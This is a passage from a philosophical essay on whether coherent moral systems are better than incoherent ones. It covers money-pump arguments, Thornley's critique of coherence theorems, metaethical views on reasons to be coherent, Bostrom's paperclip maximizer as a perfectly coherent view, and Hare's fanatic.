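Gustafsson considers several accounts of how she could keep her resolution. She might act against her preference, but he thinks that is irrational if the preference takes account of everything she cares about. Her reason for making the plan was to avoid paying for A, and by the third offer she keeps her dollar whatever she does. She might change her preferences to match the plan, but then she has given up the cycle, as the argument was meant to show she should. If making the plan leaves her unable to depart from it, she had a way of binding herself that the example didn't include. She might also care about sticking to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson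 replies that a past decision gives her no reason to do so.

Carlsmith denies that it is irrational to keep a commitment when one later prefers to break it. In a note he mentions Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a man is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if he is going to pay her when they arrive. Once in town he would rather keep his money, but if he were someone who would act on that preference, the driver would have left him in the desert.

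The hitchhiker's commitment gets him a lift and the woman's saves her a dollar, but if her preferences are moral ones, other people may lose out. At the third offer she thinks A+ is better than A, partly because all ten of the original people would be better off. If she sticks to her plan and keeps A to save a dollar, they miss out on that benefit.

### Redescribing the options

She could also say that having A with a dollar less can be a different outcome depending on what else was on offer. Perhaps she dislikes having A with a dollar less *when she could have kept A for free*, and prefers even Z to that. She would then refuse to pay at the first offer.

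Gustafsson replies that if every difference in description counted, no series of choices would be irrational, because a fine enough description would remove any cycle. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. In his example, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. If the man thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains, then staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, and separating them removes the cycle. But Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to mind being money-pumped for its own sake, since a lost chance is a sunk cost.

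This rule requires a judgement about what people can rationally care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal theory. With moral preferences, that judgement may be what is in dispute. A follower of Temkin could say that A is one outcome when the alternative is A+ and a different one when the alternative is Z.

Carlsmith recalls an example that the philosopher Johann Frick gave in a talk. A woman would rather have a moderately happy child than no child. She would rather have no child than pay for an expensive operation to have a very happy child. But if she had a moderately happy child and the operation could make the child very happy, she would be obliged to pay for it. She believes there is no such operation, so she pays to become pregnant. Then she learns that there is one, thinks it is too late to call off the pregnancy, and pays for the operation. Finally,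 she learns that she isn't pregnant yet and pays to avoid becoming pregnant.

She has paid to end up where she started, but it isn't clear that she did anything irrational. A defender of transitivity can say that having a child and neglecting an obligation to it differs from having a child when there is no such obligation. Carlsmith imagines an opponent complaining that defenders will redescribe cases whenever it suits them. That complaint is fair if the defenders have no independent account of which differences matter. For moral preferences, that account has to come from ethics rather than from a money pump.

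### Rare losses and costly repairs

Possible worlds can't be bought or sold, and Carlsmith doubts that people often trade in strict circles in real life. Gustafsson answers that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to face. On his view, if her preferences would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational now. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects.

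This answers the objection about rarity, but it makes the argument less likely to persuade an anti-realist. A woman who doesn't care about order for its own sake might still listen to someone who offers to save her money, but if he offers only to make her rational, she can ask why she should care.

To save the money she has to stop trading, and Carlsmith points out that wherever she stops, she acts against one of her preferences. If she stays at A, she passes up A+; if she stops at A+, she passes up Z; and if she stops at Z, she passes up A. She may care about satisfying each of these preferences far more than she cares about a dollar, so it is misleading to call coherence free money.

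Carlsmith adds that people who use the argument would like to say she will get more utility by becoming coherent. But she has no single scale of utility, which is why she has a cycle. She does lose something by her own standards, since she prefers A with the dollar to A without it. Whether avoiding that loss is worth giving up one of her other preferences depends on how much she would lose and how often.

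### Gaps and the dispute over coherence theorems

Some people have gaps in their preferences instead of cycles, and these gaps violate completeness. Sartre's student may be unable to rank joining the resistance against staying with his mother, yet not be indifferent between them. If he were indifferent, a slightly easier journey to his unit would be enough to make him prefer joining.

Gaps are central to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The paper criticises writers on AI safety who claimed that certain theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems these writers cited and found that none establishes this claim. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, connects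 the four axioms to expected utility and isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they apply to degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

Money-pump arguments link certain preferences to losses, but Thornley observes that they need further assumptions, which may be false. He imagines someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar comes with the egg. She might trade the egg for the album, and then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. She doesn't prefer what she gives up in either trade to what she gets, but the two trades together leave her a dollar poorer.

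Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against a preference. Gustafsson had considered a similar policy but saw nothing irrational about departing from it, since she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. He also constructs a more elaborate pump that forces people with gaps to pay, assuming that options no longer available don't affect what it is rational to choose. But Thornley doesn't need to show that departing from the policy is irrational. If she can follow it without acting against her preferences, her gaps need not lose her anything.

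The policy works less well for cyclic preferences. Thornley's proof that it never conflicts with a person's preferences assumes that those preferences are transitive. If the woman choosing between worlds turns down Z, the policy forbids her to take A+, which she likes less than Z. She must then keep A, even though she prefers A+ to A. She avoids paying, but only by acting against a preference, as she would under resolute choice.

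Some readers of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title was wrong. One offered a short theorem about an agent who can say how much it would pay to move between any two worlds. If no circular series of moves would extract money from the agent, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility theory requires much more. The critic thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, though the two agreed on most of the substance. Another commenter thought the post needed a stronger case against completeness.

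For moral systems, it matters whether a ranking has gaps or cycles. Someone who recognises several kinds of duty and can't always rank them may be able to avoid sure losses without changing her mind about anything, but this is harder for someone whose ranking is circular.

### Two lotteries

Another argument against cycles needs no trader and no series of choices, only the pairing principle that made a lottery over A, A+ and Z seem better than itself. Suppose a man prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. He must choose between two lotteries that depend on the same toss of a fair coin:

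| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Apples | Pears |
| Lottery 2 | Oranges | Grapes |

Stated exactly, the principle is that if the equally likely outcomes of two lotteries can be paired so that he prefers each outcome on one side to its partner, he should prefer the lottery on that side. (Carlsmith, whose example this is, withdrew his own wording. It required only that, for each outcome of one lottery, the other offer something better with at least the same probability. That would favour an even chance of $3 or nothing over an even chance of $1 or $2, because $3 is better than either.)

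The man prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so if we pair the fruits that way, he should prefer Lottery 1. He also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so if we pair them this second way, he should prefer Lottery 2. The principle recommends each lottery over the other, and he can't follow both recommendations.

He could adopt Gustafsson's weaker principle, which says that if a person likes every outcome of one lottery at least as much as its counterpart in another, she should like the first lottery at least as much as the second. He would then be indifferent between the two lotteries, which avoids the conflict. But indifference is an odd attitude here, because Lottery 1 gives him the fruit he prefers whichever way the coin lands.

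Or he could compare heads only with heads and tails only with tails, and so prefer Lottery 1. But if someone switches the prizes in Lottery 2, so that heads gives grapes and tails gives oranges, he then prefers Lottery 2, even though the odds of each prize are the same. He loses no money here by keeping his cycle, but he has to give up the plausible view that it doesn't matter which side of a fair coin wins which fruit.

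### Costs that a morality may impose

It would be strange to reject a moral system because it costs its holder three dollars, since moral systems often require sacrifices. Someone who thinks she must give to distant children will end up poorer than someone who buys suits, and hardly anyone would count that against her view.

But a person in a money pump can lose anything she cares about, not only money. Suppose the first offer in Gustafsson's series is A with a headache for each of its ten inhabitants. The woman still prefers this to Z, so by the same reasoning she accepts. She could have had A without the headaches, and she thinks that outcome is better. When she gives money to a distant child, her loss helps the child, whereas the headaches help nobody. Her moral preferences have led her to an outcome that is worse by her own moral standards, and she can't dismiss this as a selfish worry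 about money.

This is a much better objection to a circular ranking than the loss of a few dollars, but it tests the ranking only by its own standards, and even the paperclip view passes that test. It also doesn't prove that the ranking is false. If Temkin is right that "better than" can be circular, a trader could lead someone to cause those headaches even if all her moral beliefs were true. She would have a good reason to avoid traders, but no reason to change her mind about which worlds are better.

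## Whether the ranking claim commits one to realism

Most of the reasons for coherence that an anti-realist can give depend on something a person already wants, such as guidance, fairness, or not causing pointless headaches. People who make the ranking claim often seem to mean more than this. If a man contradicts himself about abortion and says he doesn't mind, they still think he is making a mistake. That looks like a claim about how people ought to think, whatever they happen to want, and it leads to an argument for realism:

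1. To call coherent moral systems better than incoherent ones is to make a normative claim, meaning a claim about what people ought to do or think, or have reason to prefer.
2. People who make the claim mean it to hold even for those who don't care about coherence.
3. A normative claim of that sort is true only if there are normative facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. So anyone who accepts the ranking claim must accept that there are such facts.

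The conclusion is a robust form of normative realism. Someone who agrees with every step but doubts that there are such normative facts should give up the ranking claim. An anti-realist who wants to keep the claim has to reject one of the three premises.

### Better at what?

A sharp knife is a better knife than a blunt one. People who never cook or who wish there were no knives can agree, because "better" here only compares how well the two knives do what knives are for. In the same sense, someone can call one thumbscrew better than another without endorsing torture.

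If moral systems have a function, coherent ones may be better in the sense that they perform it better. Peter Smith, for example, wanted his moral views to guide him, and it is an ordinary factual question whether a set of rules specifies what a doctor should do about a frightened patient. If this is what the ranking claim means, an anti-realist can accept it and still deny that there are any normative facts.

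But nobody made common-sense morality for a single purpose, as people make knives to cut things. Its function may be to help people live together, in which case a contradiction might improve it. Negotiators sometimes put two incompatible clauses into a peace treaty because neither side would sign without its own, and the treaty may prevent a war for years before anyone has to choose between them. So coherent systems are better for some purposes and not for others, and anyone who makes the ranking claim has to explain why guidance is the purpose that counts.

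Even agreement on the function of a moral system would leave open why anyone should want one that serves it. Smith concluded that the person with two clashing views about killing needs to revise one of them. If "better" is functional, she has learnt only that her views guide her badly, much as she might learn that her knife is blunt. Whether she has any reason to revise them depends on whether she wants the guidance they are meant to provide.

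### People who do not care

An anti-realist could reply that the ranking claim applies only to people who want their moral views to be coherent. "Don't leave your queen undefended" is advice for chess players who want to win, and the fact that other people can ignore it is no objection. Most people do mind contradicting themselves, so in most moral arguments both sides would share the standard, and that would be enough for the claim to apply to them.

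The drawback is that some criticisms no longer apply. Suppose a politician wants mercy for his friends' crimes and long sentences for the same crimes when other people commit them, and says he doesn't care about consistency. His critics can still call him unfair or cruel, but they can no longer say that contradicting himself is in itself a mistake.

The politician's critics might make a claim of intermediate strength, that his views break a rule of consistency whether or not he cares about consistency. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that rules of etiquette apply in this way to people who don't care about etiquette. If the rule is to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, a man who thinks this is nonsense and answers in the first person has still broken it, but it doesn't follow that he had any reason to answer differently. The critics' claim therefore doesn't require normative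 facts independent of attitudes. The argument leads to realism only if its second premise means that the politician has a *reason* to be coherent, whatever he cares about.

### Whether there is reason to be coherent

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a reason to be coherent, even where morality isn't involved. Worsnip describes a common distinction between *substantive rationality*, which is roughly responding correctly to one's reasons, and *structural rationality*, which is being coherent. A juror who thinks the defendant is guilty because of his haircut is substantively irrational. A juror who believes that the defendant was in Leeds all day and also that he was in London at noon is structurally irrational. Philosophers usually take structural requirements to be *wide-scope*, meaning that these requirements forbid the combination of beliefs without favouring either one.

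Niko Kolodny, in *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007), doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. The juror's evidence can't adequately support both of her beliefs about where the defendant was, so she already has a reason to drop at least one of them. If she drops whatever her evidence doesn't support, she removes the conflict without aiming at coherence.

A separate reason to be coherent would also have odd results. Suppose cameras and a train ticket place the defendant in London, and only a rumour places him in Leeds. The juror could make her beliefs coherent by trusting the rumour and ignoring the cameras. It is hard to believe she has any reason to do that. Kolodny also finds it strange to count mental tidiness as valuable for its own sake, alongside friendship and knowledge.

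His account is less helpful to an anti-realist than it may seem. He explains the appeal of coherence by pointing to reasons for particular beliefs, and a moral anti-realist can't count evidence about moral facts among those reasons. A slaveholder who believes that all people are equal could become coherent by deciding that they aren't. A moral realist can say that the slaveholder has excellent reasons to free his slaves instead, and that those reasons matter rather than coherence. An anti-realist has to explain what those reasons are without appealing to moral facts.

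Unlike Kolodny, John Broome believes that people have reason to be rational, which includes being coherent in many ways, but he admits in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) that he can't prove it. One natural argument is that people disposed to think coherently do better at most of what they ought to do. That gives them a reason to have the disposition, but it may not give them a reason to be coherent on every occasion. Similarly, the habit of locking the front door is worth having even if locking it achieves nothing on a day when the house is empty and about to be demolished.

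In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Worsnip defends a different kind of reason, about how to deliberate. When the juror is working out what to believe, she should not treat "in Leeds all day and in London at noon" as an option. She then uses her evidence to choose among the other options, so she gets no reason to prefer the rumour. Similarly, a person thinking about the drowning child should stop considering the option of keeping all three claims. This demand is stricter than weighing coherence against other merits, but it gives her no reason to swap her outlook for a monstrous one that is consistent.

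If Kolodny is right, the ranking claim is false when people mean it this strongly, and an anti-realist who gives it up avoids realism but can no longer rank coherent systems above incoherent ones in that sense. If Broome or Worsnip is right, people have reasons connected with coherence whether or not they like it, and we need an explanation of what makes this true.

### Expressivist and constructivist explanations

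An expressivist will say that no facts need to make it so, except in the thin sense of "fact". When she says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved, she expresses her opposition to kicking dogs in all circumstances, including those where she approves of it. She can treat coherence the same way. When she says "He ought to be consistent, even though he doesn't care", she expresses her opposition to contradictory views, including his, or, on Gibbard's account, her plan for what to think if she were in his position. Her attitude covers people who don't share it, so she rejects the third premise.

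She still needs to explain why some attitudes are inconsistent with others, and she can't do so by appealing to a liking for consistency. A man might both oppose contradictory moralities and tolerate them. If her only objection is that she opposes this combination of attitudes, he can oppose the combination too, while also tolerating it.

Constructivists reject the third premise too, since on their view normative truths depend on people's attitudes. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, borrow an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Suppose Ann cares above all about counting blades of grass and can't do it without a calculator, but sees no reason to buy one. On their account, Ann ought to buy a calculator because buying one follows from her attitudes, meaning that she buys one in every possible world in which her beliefs are true and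 she carries out her intentions. Whether she thinks she ought to buy it makes no difference.

R. Jay Wallace asks what gives rules of reasoning authority over someone like Ann. If the rules depend on her values, they might not apply to her. If they are normative truths that hold regardless of her values, the constructivist has become a realist about them. If they aren't normative, it is unclear why she should obey them. Schwartz and Velasco accept that the rules aren't normative, and deny that Ann needs to obey or accept any such rule. They compare her to someone who believes the premises of a valid argument. In Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the tortoise, the tortoise won't draw a conclusion until Achilles adds the rule of inference as another premise, then asks for another rule, and so on without end. But the conclusion already followed from the original premises, just as buying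 a calculator follows from Ann's attitudes.

This explains how an "ought" can apply to someone who is indifferent to it, but it works badly for people who are incoherent. Suppose Ann intends to spend all of today counting grass and also all of it asleep. She can't do both, so no possible world meets the condition. It is then trivially true that she buys a calculator in every world that meets it, and equally true that she doesn't buy one in any of them. By that definition she ought to do everything, and also ought not to. Schwartz and Velasco also give a looser version, on which Ann ought to do whatever best satisfies her values and beliefs taken together. That avoids the absurd result, but it may make her inconsistency look harmless, as if she only wanted to do more than she had time for.

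### Coherence as part of valuing

Street and Korsgaard have a more ambitious answer for the politician who says consistency bores him. They think some coherence is *constitutive* of valuing things, so a person with none would not be valuing anything. If so, the ranking claim could hold for everyone who values anything, whether or not they care about coherence, without anything independent of valuers having to make it true.

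Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, sets out Street's version. Suppose a man says that he has conclusive reason to get to Rome today, knows that he can only get there by plane, and says that he has no reason to take one. Street thinks he has made no judgement about his reasons, rather than a mistaken one, just as someone who moves chess pieces at random isn't playing chess at all, rather than playing it badly. If he doesn't know that he needs a plane, he has judged that he has reason to go, and by his own standards he has a reason to fly.

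Korsgaard makes a similar claim about willing. On her view, a movement is someone's action only if the person as a whole brings it about, which a person with a divided will can't do. Korsgaard thinks a great deal follows from this, including that everyone must value humanity. Street thinks much less follows, and allows that a perfectly coherent person could value very odd things.

Even if this defence succeeds, it covers only part of the ranking claim. Street's examples concern people who see that two of their views conflict and keep both. Someone who hasn't noticed that her views about suits and drowning children conflict still values things, and so does someone with a circular ranking or a set of unrelated rules.

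Like the threshold reading, the defence may leave nothing openly incoherent to rank below the coherent systems. Korsgaard's comparison with houses helps avoid this problem. A house is for shelter, and one with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. If coherence is to valuing as shelter is to houses, a person's values can fall short of coherence by degrees and still be values. This is the functional sense of "better" again, except that people can't stop valuing as they can stop using a knife.

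*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a further objection. Suppose someone choosing lunch judges both that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that she ought to have the salad and not the soup, while knowing she can't have both. On Street's view these cancel out as judgements, so they give her no reason for either dish. But both dishes are cheap, filling and nice, so surely she has some reason to choose each. Street can settle some conflicts by asking which judgement is more deeply held. If someone thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, but it contains nuts and she is allergic to them, her deeper wish for a long life overrides that judgement. This doesn't help in the lunch case, because neither judgement is held deeply enough to override the other.

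Deriving the woman's reasons from her earlier judgement that she ought to eat something requires the principle that people have reason to take any sufficient means to what they ought to do. But suicide is a sufficient means of ending hunger, and a happy person will judge that she has no reason at all to kill herself. This difficulty matters for coherence because constructivists want to criticise people on the basis of their own values. An open contradiction weakens that basis to the extent that it damages the person's values.

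### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects that facts about what agency involves can't give anyone a reason to be coherent. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without whatever is constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard tells it that it isn't really acting, it can answer that it is happy with "shmacting". Enoch thinks it can ignore the standards of agency unless it has a reason to be an agent, just as someone who pushes chess pieces about for fun can ignore the rules of chess.

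Korsgaard's defenders have replied that nobody can ask this question from outside agency, because asking for a reason is already deliberating, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to try to win it. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, says that agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. That seems plausible, since a person has a reason to take her hand off a hot stove without needing a reason to be a creature that feels pain.

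However that dispute is resolved, agency doesn't seem to require much coherence. People with contradictory views about abortion hold down jobs, keep promises and vote. They already have whatever coherence agency requires, so being agents gives them no obvious reason to want more.

Constructivists also have to show that their view is a real alternative to the older ones. In *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, Hussain considers the claim that Bishop Stubbs was irrational. A constructivist may say this means only that certain people, following a certain procedure, would reach a certain result. Hussain asks whether that second claim is itself normative. If it can be stated without normative terms, the constructivist has explained normative facts as ordinary ones, which many realists also do. If it is normative, and realists or expressivists are right about it, then they are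 right about Stubbs too. To keep the view distinct, the constructivist has to explain the second claim by a third of the same sort, the third by a fourth, and so on without end.

But someone could build a parallel series starting from the claim that Stubbs was *not* irrational. Every step in each series holds only if the next one does, and neither series reaches anything that would make it the correct one. (The example comes from Bertrand Russell, who objected to the coherence theory of truth by pointing out that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" could belong to a coherent set of falsehoods.) Hussain finds it hard to tell whether the problem is fatal.

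The same two series are possible for "contradictory moralities are worse" and its denial. Schwartz and Velasco can end theirs with facts about what a person's attitudes entail, because those facts aren't normative. By Hussain's classification, their theory probably reduces normative facts to other facts. It would then count as normative realism in the broad sense, but not as robust realism, because the facts still depend on people's attitudes.

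### From standards of belief to moral facts

Even if all these replies fail, and it is a fact independent of anyone's attitudes that people ought to be coherent, that fact would not be a moral one. The same standard applies to beliefs about volcanoes, and a geologist who contradicts herself about lava doesn't wrong anyone by doing so. A moral error theorist could accept the standard and hold that a coherent morality, like a coherent astrology, avoids one fault but is still untrue. An expressivist about morality could accept it too, but she would also need a standard for attitudes or plans, because a rule against contradictory beliefs doesn't apply to moral judgements if they aren't beliefs.

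Terence Cuneo tries to close this gap in *The Normative Web* (2007). His argument concerns *epistemic facts*, which are facts about what people have reason to believe, such as the fact that it is unreasonable to think the earth is flat. In outline, it runs:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first step by arguing that epistemic facts share the features that make people suspicious of moral facts. Both seem to apply to people regardless of what they want, and it is hard to see how a scientist would detect either. Garfinkel, in *Realism and Rationality*, notes that nearly all the standard objections to moral realism count equally against normative realism in general. For the second step, Cuneo argues that someone who denies that there are epistemic facts can't claim that anybody has a reason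 to agree with her. If his argument works, a person who accepts the ranking claim as an independent standard for belief must also be a moral realist, even if she thought she was only talking about logic.

Critics reply that epistemic norms are unavoidable in argument and moral norms aren't. Two people can argue about whether there are moral facts without relying on any moral standard, but not without relying on standards of evidence and consistency. This difference is real, but it shows only that anyone who argues has to *use* epistemic standards. An expressivist could explain that by saying that people who argue share certain attitudes. Enoch's remark about games that nobody can leave applies here too.

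Norms other than epistemic ones may also be unavoidable. Garfinkel quotes a later book in which Enoch imagines a disillusioned law student wondering whether to study philosophy instead. While deciding, the student assumes that some answers are better than others, and Enoch suggests that people can't give up this sort of deliberation altogether. If so, norms for choice may be as hard to escape as norms for belief. But the student could decide without considering morality, so moral norms would still be easier to avoid than either.

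Another way to resist Cuneo is to say that epistemic norms depend on an aim, so that people ought to follow the evidence only if they want true beliefs. Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends, but overhears a stranger describing the ending, still has a reason to believe what she heard. She may want true beliefs in general, but that desire isn't obviously what gives her this reason.

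### Anti-realists with firm views about rationality

Garfinkel mainly criticizes a tension he sees in the views of rationalists, a community of people, many of them online, who are interested in how to reason well. Many of them deny that there are facts about what anyone should do or think. Yet they tend to treat it as correct that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and that people should do whatever they expect will best fulfil their preferences. They also argue about which decision theory is right, but if there are no such facts, no decision theory is right. Garfinkel compares this to an atheist taking a keen interest in which god is the true one. He considers whether they are only expressing approval of certain methods, but he finds that hard to reconcile with how they talk, since they seem to regard other methods as mistaken.

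He also criticises the inference that because there are no facts about what we should do, we should just do what we want. He says we might as well conclude that we should open souvenir shops. Someone who stops believing in moral truth can make the same mistake by deciding that the best morality must be the most coherent one, thinking coherence is the only standard left. But if there are no normative facts, there is no fact that coherence is better either.

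An anti-realist can keep much of what she wanted to say. She can point out that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money, and that most people would hate that. Those are claims about consequences and what people want. She is in difficulty only if she adds that someone who doesn't mind losing is mistaken, and means "mistaken" in more than the thin sense.

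Garfinkel also objects that if anti-realism is true, it can't also be true that we should believe it. That is awkward for anyone trying to persuade others of it, but it doesn't make anti-realism false, because a claim can be true even if nobody has any reason to believe it. For example, the number of pebbles on a beach may be even although nobody has any reason to think so. Garfinkel doesn't quite call himself a realist, because he is also suspicious of the idea that there are facts about what we should do.

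How much a person takes on by accepting the ranking claim therefore depends on what she means by it:

| What she means by calling coherent systems better | What she has to accept |
|---|---|
| Only a coherent system could be wholly true. | Moral realism, though not necessarily robust realism, if "true" has more than its thin sense |
| They do a certain job better, such as guiding people. | Facts about what does the job, and no form of realism about norms |
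| They do better by a standard that she and her listeners share. | Facts about the standard and what meets it, and again no realism about norms |
| She is against incoherence in everyone, including people who don't mind it. | Expressivism will do, if expressivists can explain why attitudes conflict |
| Anyone who values anything is already committed to some coherence. | Normative truths that depend on valuers: normative realism in the broad sense, but not the robust kind |
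| Everyone has reason to be coherent, and this doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. | Robust normative realism, and moral realism too if Cuneo is right |
| Incoherence is a moral fault, for instance because it is unfair. | Moral realism if she means that this is true in more than the thin sense, and otherwise only a moral attitude |

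## Why coherence alone cannot rank moral systems

Someone can decide what they mean by calling coherent moral systems better without knowing how much coherence counts. On the strict reading, coherence outweighs everything else combined, so every coherent system is better than every incoherent one. The paperclip view is a good test of that reading because it is about as coherent as a moral system can be, and hardly anyone would accept it.

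### Wanting paperclips and claiming that they matter

The example comes from early writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to show how well-meaning programmers might make a disastrous mistake when giving a powerful machine its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky used it on an internet mailing list in March 2003 and has said that, as far as he knows, he thought of it first. He was describing a different mistake, in which nobody asks for paperclips but the machine ends up with a goal that looks completely arbitrary to humans.

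The example rests on the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and want only to make paperclips, or to count the grains of sand on an island.

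Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Because of cases like the second, Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, limited to goals that are not too complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Within those limits, an agent could even have an impossible goal, such as disproving *modus ponens* within classical logic.

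The thesis does not imply that all goals are equally good, or that there are no moral truths. Bostrom points out that it could hold even if there were objective moral facts and everyone who fully understood them acted on them, because an agent might plan superbly but lack the ability to understand them. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

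The possibility of a paperclip maximizer is no evidence that paperclips matter, because the machine need not have any opinion about what matters. A person who believes that only paperclips matter may do very little about it. She might spend her evenings playing with her children and feel guilty for not making paperclips. A machine that regularly passed up chances to make paperclips would not be a paperclip maximizer. But the claim that coherent moral systems are better than incoherent ones applies only to the woman, because the machine makes no moral claims and so has no moral system to assess.

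### A nearly perfect score

Her view is easy to state exactly. For any outcome *x* that contains a finite number of paperclips, let *n(x)* be that number. Then the value of *x* is *n(x)*, and for any two outcomes:

- *x* is better than *y* exactly when *n(x)* > *n(y)*.
- *x* and *y* are equally good exactly when *n(x)* = *n(y)*.

To tell people what to do, she can add that they ought to choose an act that leads to the most paperclips or, if they are unsure of the results, to the highest expected number. (This takes for granted that everyone knows what counts as a paperclip.)

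We can show that these claims are consistent by temporarily reading "better than" as "contains more paperclips than". The first claim then means that *x* contains more paperclips than *y* exactly when it contains more paperclips than *y*, which is trivially true, as is the second claim. If someone could derive a contradiction from the paperclip view, the same steps would derive one from facts about counting. The woman means more than this by "better", but that doesn't affect whether the steps are valid. Most people's moral views are less coherent than hers. For example, they tend to accept all three claims about suits and drowning children, which can't all be true.

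A person whose moral rule is to maximize the expected number of paperclips also avoids moral dilemmas. As long as she has a finite number of options, at least one of them leads to the highest expected number, so she can always follow the rule. Agamemnon would only have to estimate how many paperclips would eventually exist if he sacrificed his daughter and how many if he spared her, then choose the option with more. If the numbers were equal, he could do either.

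Someone who ranks worlds only by how many paperclips they contain cannot rank them in a circle. If world A contains 12 paperclips, A+ contains 7 and Z contains 30, then Z is best and A+ is worst, however many people live in each world and however happy they are. Someone with the usual views about population may rank the three worlds in a circle, and a clever trader could then lead her to give ten people headaches without gaining anything. The paperclip view doesn't have this weakness, because ranking gambles by their expected number of paperclips satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.

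The view that we should maximise the number of paperclips meets Sayre-McCord's demand that a moral theory link all its principles and answer every moral question it recognises. Like utilitarianism, it has one principle, and that principle is easier to apply because paperclips are easier to count than units of happiness. By contrast, a person who tells the truth, is gentle with horses and visits her grandparents' graves may have no idea what connects her rules.

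On the strict reading, the paperclip view therefore ranks above the moral views of nearly everyone who has ever lived. The reading also implies that a kind but muddled person would improve her moral outlook by caring only about paperclips.

Coherence also cannot help us choose between fully coherent systems. If we replace "paperclips" with "staples" in the definitions above, the new view does exactly as well on every test. So does the view that paperclips are the only *bad* thing, on which one outcome is better than another when it contains fewer of them. That view disagrees with the original about every pair of outcomes with different numbers of paperclips.

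### Hare's fanatic

Nobody seems to hold the paperclip view, so a defender of the strict reading might hope that humans who are consistent and apply their principles to themselves will not end up with anything so bad. The British philosopher R. M. Hare did much to make that hope plausible, but he also described a kind of person who would be a counterexample.

Hare thought that moral judgements are universal prescriptions. Someone who says that a person ought to do something prescribes the same act for every situation with the same features, whichever role she herself would occupy. *Freedom and Reason* (Hare 1963) presents this as a requirement of logic from which no substantive moral conclusions follow. But it has considerable force once we add facts about what people want.

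The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes Hare's best-known example. Ann owes money to Ben, and Ben owes money to Carl (the names are added here). The law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. If Ben says he *ought* to have Ann imprisoned, he commits himself to the principle that creditors should imprison their debtors when that is the only way to get their money. He must then accept that Carl should have him imprisoned, which he is unlikely to do. The argument still has some force even if Ben has no debts, because he must still say that he should go to prison if he were ever in Ann's position.

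The argument works on Ben because he doesn't want to go to prison. Hare admitted in the same book that it fails against a *fanatic*, someone so devoted to an ideal that he will sacrifice his own interests to it as well as other people's. *Fanático moral* (Oliveira, 2021) recounts the standard case. A Nazi believes that Jews must be exterminated. When he sees conclusive proof that he and his family are Jewish, he agrees that they should all go to the camps.

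Oliveira explains that Hare expected most fanatics to be "impure", meaning they reason badly, have their facts wrong, or can't imagine what their victims go through. A "pure" fanatic makes none of these mistakes and keeps his ideal anyway. In 1963 Hare argued that pure fanatics are very few and do great harm mainly by misleading people who would not agree with them if they thought clearly. He did not claim to find a logical error in the pure fanatic. His claims about the number and influence of pure fanatics may be true, but they have no bearing on whether a pure fanatic's morality is coherent.

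Hare later tried to show that almost no one could be a pure fanatic. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that a person can't fully know what someone else is suffering unless she comes to want, as strongly as the sufferer does, that it should stop if she were in his place. A Nazi who fully understood what his victims were going through would therefore acquire wishes as strong as theirs and would have to weigh them against his own. He could keep his ideal only if his desire to see it realised was stronger than all the desires on the other side, which Hare thought extremely unlikely. Hare had arrived at a form of utilitarianism in which people should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones.

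The blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) objects that imagining a desire is different from having it. The Nazi can agree that he would desperately want to live if he were Jewish without now wanting his imagined Jewish self to live. The discussion below the post applies the same distinction to someone who imagines becoming a racist. She does not want her racist preferences satisfied in that case, and hopes that other people would expose her to more diversity and help her change. According to the post, Hare knew of the distinction but believed that anyone who imagined the other person's desires vividly enough would come to share them.

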